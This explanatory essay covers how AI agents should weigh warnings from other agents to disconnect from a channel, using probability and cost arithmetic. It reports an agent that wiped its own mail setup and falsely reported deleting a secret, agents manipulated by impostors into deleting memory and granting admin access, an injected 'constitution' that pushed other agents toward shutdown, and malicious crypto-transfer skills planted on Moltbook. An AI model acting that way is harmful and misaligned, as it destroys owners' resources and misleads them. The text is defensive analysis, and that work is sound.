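An owner who suspects an infection should restore the agent before reconnecting any channel. The owner can then reconnect channels one at a time in order of need, starting with known contacts and reviewing outgoing messages for a while. If the worm reappears, its source is easier to find when only one channel has changed.

The backlog of unread messages may contain the original attack, perhaps in many copies. A newly cleaned agent that reads it with full permissions could be compromised again. The owner can first run the backlog through an updated filter, delete the known attack, and let the agent read the rest in a session without tools.

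It also helps to decide at the start what would end the disconnection, such as clean start-up files and a block on the malicious skill. Another attack is always possible, so an owner who waits until the danger is gone may never reconnect the agent.

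## When one agent advises another to disconnect

An owner normally decides when to disconnect an agent, but another agent may suggest it first. Suppose Ben's agent tells Ana's agent that a forum they both use is full of malicious posts and that Ana's agent should leave. The advice could prevent an infection, but the same message could also come from an attacker who wants Ana's agent offline or from an agent that has misread a few odd posts.

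### The argument for leaving

The case for following the advice has five premises:

1. The forum is probably dangerous.
2. The defences of Ana's agent may fail.
3. The expected harm from staying exceeds the cost of leaving.
4. Ben's agent is sincere and uninfected.
5. Ana's agent may leave without asking Ana.

If all five claims are true, Ana's agent should leave. But each faces a serious objection, and the replies to those objections mostly support a smaller step than leaving.

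Most channels are safe most of the time, so a single warning seldom makes danger probable. Disconnecting is still justified if the danger is likely enough to outweigh the disruption. People leave a building when the smoke alarm goes off, even though most alarms are false, because going outside takes a few minutes and a fire could kill them.

Doubts about the agent's defences are a reason to heed the warning, but also a reason to distrust it. If persuasive text can fool Ana's agent, the warning may be fooling it too. A stronger model is harder to fool with either forum posts or a false warning, but it can still be fooled. The agent should therefore take only steps that do little damage if the warning is false. For example, it can stop reading the forum for an hour, but it shouldn't delete its account there.

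Ben's agent also can't judge what Ana would lose by leaving the forum. It may know that the forum is full of spam without knowing that Ana finds most of her customers there. It therefore has good reason to report what it found and leave the decision to Ana. Ana's agent still shouldn't ignore the report, since a short pause does little harm in most jobs.

The hardest premise to establish is that the adviser is sincere. An infected agent can send the same warning from its usual account, and Ana's agent has no way to inspect Ben's. But the warning can still be useful if somebody can check its content elsewhere. If it names a malicious skill, Ana can look the skill up on the developers' website and has little need to rely on the sender.

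Finally, an owner who lets an agent use a channel hasn't also allowed it to abandon the channel. But an owner who is asleep can't give permission, and an attack may take only minutes. Ana can settle this in advance, for example by letting the agent pause any channel except her own for up to two hours, as long as it tells her at once.

### How much a warning should change the estimate

Suppose 2% of channels like this forum are dangerous at any given time, and agents warn about 60% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the safe ones. Among 1,000 such channels, agents would warn about 12 of the 20 dangerous ones and 49 of the 980 safe ones. Only 12 of the 61 warnings would be right, so one warning raises the chance that a channel is dangerous from 2% to about 20%.

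The same calculation is easier to extend in terms of odds:

odds after the warning = odds before × (warning rate if dangerous / warning rate if safe).

The odds start at 1 to 49. The ratio of the two warning rates is 60/5 = 12, so the odds after one warning are 12 to 49. A second, independent warning multiplies them by 12 again, to 144 to 49, which is a probability of about 75%.

A second agent's warning is independent only if that agent noticed the danger itself. If it forwards whatever the first agent wrote, it will do so whether or not the forum is dangerous, so the estimate stays at 20%. Even partial copying removes most of the second warning's value as evidence. Suppose the second agent repeats the first agent's warning half the time and judges for itself the other half. Once the first agent has warned, the second will also warn in 80% of dangerous cases and 52.5% of safe ones, which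 raises the estimate only to 27%. Agents that run on the same model and read the same posts may well be this dependent on each other.

Attackers can also make warnings useless by sending false ones. If 60% of safe channels produce a warning, the ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 2%. Even if only 20% of safe channels produce one, a warning raises the estimate only to about 6%.

These rates are assumptions, and 60% is probably generous for an open forum. In the study of attack posts on Moltbook by Zhang, Mei and colleagues, only 7.5% of replies were defensive. Rare warnings can still be informative if false ones are even rarer, because rates of 6% and 0.5% also give a ratio of 12. But the absence of a warning is then much weaker evidence of safety. It lowers the chance of danger from 2% to only 1.9%, compared with 0.9% at the original rates.

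### When a pause is worth its cost

Let *q* be the chance that the channel is dangerous and *H* the average harm if the agent stays on a dangerous channel. A pause costs *C* and prevents a share *r* of the harm. Staying then costs *qH* on average, and pausing costs *C* + *q*(1 − *r*)*H*. Pausing is the cheaper option if

*C* < *qrH*, which is the same as *q* > *C* / (*rH*).

Before any warning, with *q* at 2%, a pause is justified only if the harm it can prevent is more than 50 times the loss it causes. After one warning, the harm must be about 5 times the loss, and after two independent warnings, only 1.3 times.

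A pause has a further benefit if it gives the owner time to find out whether the warning is true. Suppose a dangerous forum would do $800 of harm on average, and the danger lasts two days. Being disconnected costs $10 an hour and prevents all the harm. If Ana can find out the truth within two hours, the expected costs are:

| Situation | Stay | Leave for two days | Pause for two hours and ask Ana |
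|---|---|---|---|
| Before any warning | $16 | $480 | $29 |
| One warning | $157 | $480 | $110 |
| Two independent warnings | $597 | $480 | $363 |

The last column is the $20 cost of the pause plus *q* times $460, the cost of staying disconnected for the other 46 hours if Ana confirms the danger. Disconnecting for two days immediately is never better than pausing to ask first, because the pause is the first two hours of the longer disconnection.

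In this example, pausing costs less than staying once the chance of danger exceeds about 6%. One warning raises the chance well above that, unless attackers send false warnings in about a fifth of safe cases. But if Ana needs 12 hours to answer, pausing to ask her costs $191 after one warning, which is more than staying. The agent would then do better to keep reading the forum in a session without tools. After two warnings, a 12-hour pause costs $389 but is still the cheapest of the three options.

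An agent that pauses after every warning gives strangers a way to switch it off. Somebody who sent one false warning every two hours could keep Ana's agent off the forum permanently, costing her $240 a day. She could prevent this by letting the agent pause on its own only once or twice a day. After that, it would report further warnings to her but keep working until she answered.

### Doug's warning to Mira

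"Agents of Chaos" describes a case in which one agent's warning to another mostly worked. The exchange began when Andy, who owned the agents Doug and Mira, reminded them to check their email and handle the replies. They posted summaries of their recent work in a shared Discord channel and read each other's. Mira's summary showed that it had moved a file for a researcher whose identical request Doug had refused.

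Doug told Mira that the researcher was following a pattern with both of them, starting with a legitimate conversation about research, then asking for lists of files, then asking them to move some. Mira asked Andy whether it should be more like Doug. In the same exchange, Mira agreed with Doug and said it would refuse such requests from the researcher in future.

Doug's warning was useful because it gave Mira first-hand evidence that the researcher was making the same requests elsewhere, which Mira could not have known on its own. Mira could then compare the pattern with its own messages. The advice was also narrow. Mira stopped granting one kind of request from one person and kept every channel open, so a mistake by Doug would have done Andy little harm.

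However, Mira changed its policy without waiting for the guidance it had asked for. Shapira and colleagues ask whether agents should have this much influence over one another's policies, and whether such changes should need the owner's approval. It seems reasonable to let an agent become more cautious for a day on another agent's advice, but to require approval before it makes the change permanent, because otherwise anyone who can imitate a warning from Doug can permanently change Mira's policy.

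### An email against the owner

The researcher who emailed Doug and Mira in Andy's name was in effect advising them to disconnect from Andy, their owner. He asked them to stop listening to the "fake Andy" on Discord while the "real" one recovered his accounts. If they had obeyed, a stranger would have taken Andy's place, and Andy could no longer have corrected them.

The two agents were right to refuse, but the reply from Andy's Discord account should not have changed their estimate, because someone who had stolen the account would have answered the same way. Their agreement with each other also added little, because both ran on the same model and trusted the same account. One agent remarked that the other had caught the attack too and called this good redundancy. Shapira and colleagues describe it as an echo chamber.

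Mira listed the possibility that somebody really had taken over Andy's account, but didn't pursue it. The agents could have allowed for that possibility without believing the email, by continuing to accept routine requests from the Discord account while postponing anything irreversible, such as handing over passwords, until Andy confirmed it by telephone. That would have done little harm if the email was a lie, and far less harm than obeying a thief if it was true. But agents often can't reach a trusted person outside the affected platforms, so an owner has to set up a way to do this before anything goes wrong.

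### Shutdown advice from an infected colleague

Knowing the sender isn't enough reason to trust advice to disconnect, because the sender may be acting under a stranger's influence, as Ash was when it emailed Flux. The editable "constitution" contained instructions for Ash to get other agents to shut down, and Ash sent Flux six manipulative emails. In one, according to The Decoder's *An OpenClaw AI agent asked to delete a confidential email*, Ash tried to get Flux to reveal its shutdown procedure. Shapira and colleagues don't report how Flux responded, so the case doesn't show whether other agents would follow such advice.

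Flux had ordinary reasons to trust these emails, since Ash was a known colleague writing from its real account. But six emails from one agent should count as only one warning. Ash had also shared the constitution with a third agent, Jarvis. If Jarvis had followed it and written to Flux too, Flux would have received two warnings that seemed separate but came from the same document.

Suppose an infected agent always tells others to disconnect, whether or not the channel is dangerous. With the earlier numbers, one warning raises the chance of danger from 2% to 20% if no colleagues are infected, to 17% if 1% are, and to only about 5% if 20% are. Warnings are therefore least informative during an outbreak. However, the channel is also more likely to be dangerous then, so the owner should start from a higher figure than 2%.

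Shutting down is also a worse response than pausing a channel. An agent that has shut itself down can't tell its owner why, and it can't start again if the warning turns out to be false. It should leave the decision to shut down to its owner, or to monitoring software that the owner controls.

### Pressure to leave a server

A demand to disconnect can also start from a real complaint. Ash had published a document naming six researchers without their consent. When one of them, Alex, objected, Ash apologised and offered to remove his name. Alex said this was not enough and kept raising his demands. Ash deleted the researchers' names from its memory files and showed him a record of the changes. It refused to delete the whole file, even when another agent argued that losing its memory would not end its identity. But it agreed to leave the server when Alex told it to.

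Ash then stopped answering people who had nothing to do with the dispute. It couldn't leave, because only an administrator could remove it, and Alex treated each further minute of its presence as a new injury. The complaint was justified, but leaving would have done nothing about the published names. Ash's first offer would have dealt with the harm directly, with almost no loss to its owner.

The dispute ended when Ash's owner, Chris, stepped in, after Ash had spent more than an hour promising to leave. Chris told Ash that the server was its own and that it should kick out anyone who wanted it gone, and Ash immediately agreed to stay. Ash could have avoided most of the argument by asking him at the start. Chris's answer was hardly more proportionate than Alex's demand, since following it would have meant expelling a person with a genuine grievance. But the decision was Chris's to make, and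 he could see the consequences and change his mind.

### The mail client that Ash disabled

In the study's first case, Ash cut itself off from email and gained nothing. A researcher who didn't own Ash emailed it a made-up password and asked it to keep the password secret. Ash agreed, but then revealed on Discord that a secret existed, so the researcher asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email. When she insisted, it suggested resetting its entire local email setup, which it called the "nuclear" solution. It asked her to confirm and did the reset when she agreed.

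Ash reported that it had deleted the secret, but the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's server, where Chris could read it. Ash had also lost its access to mail, and Chris had to reinstall the software by hand.

Ash asked for confirmation before taking a drastic step, but it asked the person who wanted the step taken. If asked, Chris would probably have refused, or deleted the email himself in a few seconds. Ash also announced success without checking whether the email was gone. Shapira and colleagues point out that it could have asked the researcher to change the password, which would have made the email harmless wherever it was. An agent advised to disconnect should look for a similar option first. If the danger is a stolen key, for example, the owner can replace the key and keep the channel.

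### Warnings among agents on Moltbook

On Moltbook, warnings reach agents that share no owner or history with the sender. Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* describes several. One account drew readers with an emotional story in which it had decided to publish its abusive owner's cryptocurrency key in revenge. The account's other posts contained instructions for agents to build a skill that transfers cryptocurrency without asking for confirmation. In the comments, some agents explained how the attack worked and told others not to process the post. One warned that it could spread like a worm. Another post tried to attract votes by claiming to be going viral, and agents pointed out the trick.

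These warnings concerned particular posts, so an agent could act on them and stay on Moltbook. Zenity Labs calls the warnings an early form of agent-driven threat detection, but doesn't claim to know how they arose and hasn't verified that any of the attacks succeeded. A person may have told some of the agents to look for attacks. It is also unknown how many readers changed their behaviour because of a comment.

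*OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (Manik and Wang, 2026) studied cautionary replies more systematically, using 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments from 14,490 agents. A post counted as "action-inducing" if it contained any of a list of cues, such as "run", "should" or "how to", and 18.4% of posts did. The study used keywords to sort the comments into endorsements, cautions, toxic replies and everything else, and most fell into the last group. Endorsements were more common than cautions overall, but cautions made up a larger share of the replies to action-inducing posts than of the replies to other posts.

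Manik and Wang interpret this as selective social regulation, in which agents challenge risky instructions without human oversight. The pattern is encouraging, but the evidence for that reading is weak. The study would count a recipe as action-inducing, and also a warning not to run a program. To judge how well a caution signals danger, one would need to compare how often cautions follow dangerous posts and safe ones, but the study compares posts with and without instructions. It also treats everything on the site as the work of autonomous agents, although people evidently wrote or directed much of it. Manik and Wang acknowledge that they have no data on whether any agent carried out an instruction.

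Comments also give limited protection because there are so few of them. Even if every comment was on a different post, at least 85% of the posts in the data had no comments. An agent that distrusts a post only after others object would get no help with most posts.

A warning can spread the attack it describes. In *Spam Patterns on Moltbook*, an AI agent called Tom describes a month of reading the site every four hours. Tom warns about a post that links to a suspicious "skill", but prints the link in full, so a careless agent reading the warning might open it. A safer warning would name the account and describe the link without reproducing it. Tom stayed on the site, where it downvoted spam without replying and considered keeping its own blocklist.

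Human review can make warnings more reliable. Zenity Labs mentions a new threat feed where agents report suspected attacks and people still review the findings. If review cut false warnings from 5% to 1% of safe cases without losing any true ones, a single warning would raise the estimated chance of danger from 2% to 55%. Review takes time, so such a feed would help more with a malicious skill that stays on a registry for weeks than with a flood of posts that lasts a minute.

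### False warnings that spread

A false warning can behave like the malware it describes. In November 1994, people began to email each other about a virus called "Good Times", which didn't exist. The first known warning, dated 15 November, was five sentences long and included a Christmas greeting. It told people not to open any message with the subject line "Good Times" because it would ruin their files.

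Later versions were longer and more alarming. They claimed the virus would send itself to every address in the reader's mail and could damage the processor with an "nth-complexity infinite binary loop", a meaningless phrase. They also cited a warning from the US Federal Communications Commission. The emails usually had "Good Times" in the subject line, so anyone who followed the advice literally would have deleted the next copy unread. Many people forwarded the warning instead, so it spread from contact to contact, as the virus supposedly did.

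Agents can forward messages much faster than people. After seeing Doug warn Mira, Shapira and colleagues tested whether agents would also spread a false alarm about a person, the defamatory warning that an impostor got Ash to send to its contacts. Ash contacted at least 52 agents, according to a log of the session. It also tried to post the warning on Moltbook, and failed only because the site had suspended its account for an unrelated reason. If every agent that believed such a warning sent it to 52 new recipients, the number of agents forwarding it would keep growing as long as more than about 2% of recipients believed it.

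If a false warning persuades agents to save it, abandon a useful channel and tell others to do the same, it meets all the conditions for an infection, even if the agent that started it made an honest mistake. A filter would have trouble stopping it because it looks just like a true warning.

An agent can make an honest mistake when it accuses another. Soon after Ash wrote about the deleted password on Moltbook, another agent put Ash on a public list of "arrests" for credential theft, alleging that Ash had accessed and deleted confidential information without authorization. The charge was wrong, because the researcher had given Ash the password and asked for the deletion. Any agent that used the list to decide whom to avoid would have cut Ash off because of a misunderstanding.

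Some hoaxes also explain away the evidence against them. In 2002, emails told people to delete a file called jdbgmgr.exe, supposedly a virus that antivirus programs couldn't detect. The programs found nothing because the file was a normal part of Windows. Deleting it did little harm to most people, since only some Java developers needed it. A message to an agent could likewise claim that an attack gets past every filter, so that a clean scan seems to confirm the danger. An agent should give such a claim no weight unless the sender offers other evidence that the agent or its owner can check.

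Ignoring all warnings would also be a mistake. Email viruses were real by 1999, when the Melissa virus sent itself to the first 50 entries in a victim's address book and some organisations suspended their email because of the traffic. Someone who had learned from "Good Times" to dismiss every virus warning would have been badly prepared for Melissa.

### Pausing first and asking the owner

If an attack is spreading in minutes, an agent that waits for its owner's advice may be infected before the owner answers. But pausing the suspect channel is just as fast as leaving it, and stops the same new messages. If the warning turns out to be false, an agent that has paused can resume, whereas one that has deleted its account, wiped its memory or shut itself down may need hours of its owner's time.

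When Ana's agent receives the warning from Ben's, it could therefore do the following:

1. It pauses the forum, and only the forum, for the two hours that Ana has allowed.
2. It sends Ana a short report that names the sender, describes the claim, and states what it has and hasn't been able to confirm.
3. It postpones irreversible actions on its other channels, but carries on with routine work there.
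4. If Ana doesn't answer in time, it follows a rule that she chose beforehand, such as reading the forum without tools.

Ana's agent should send its report to the fixed address that she keeps open for its reports, because the warning can't influence that route. It shouldn't use a telephone number that Ben's agent supplies for confirming the danger, or accept approval from whoever contacts it next under Ana's name. When a participant in "Agents of Chaos" changed his Discord name to "Chris", Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID was wrong. But when he opened a new private channel under the same name, Ash believed him, deleted its own memory and configuration files at his request, and gave him administrative access.

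If Ana's agent is already infected, its report may be misleading or never arrive, so conventional software should also alert her whenever the agent pauses a channel.

The procedure also burdens Ana, because about four in five single warnings are false under the original assumptions. The agent can reduce this burden by combining copies of the same warning into one report and by checking simple claims first, such as whether the developers have listed the named skill as malicious.

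Ben's agent can also make its advice easier to use. It should report what happened, when, and whether it saw this itself or heard about it from another agent. It should suggest the narrowest step that would help, such as avoiding one account, and it shouldn't ask Ana's agent to forward the message. The best option is to tell Ben, who can phone Ana. A call is slower than a message between their agents, but if Ben and Ana know each other's voices, it would be much harder for an infected agent to fake.
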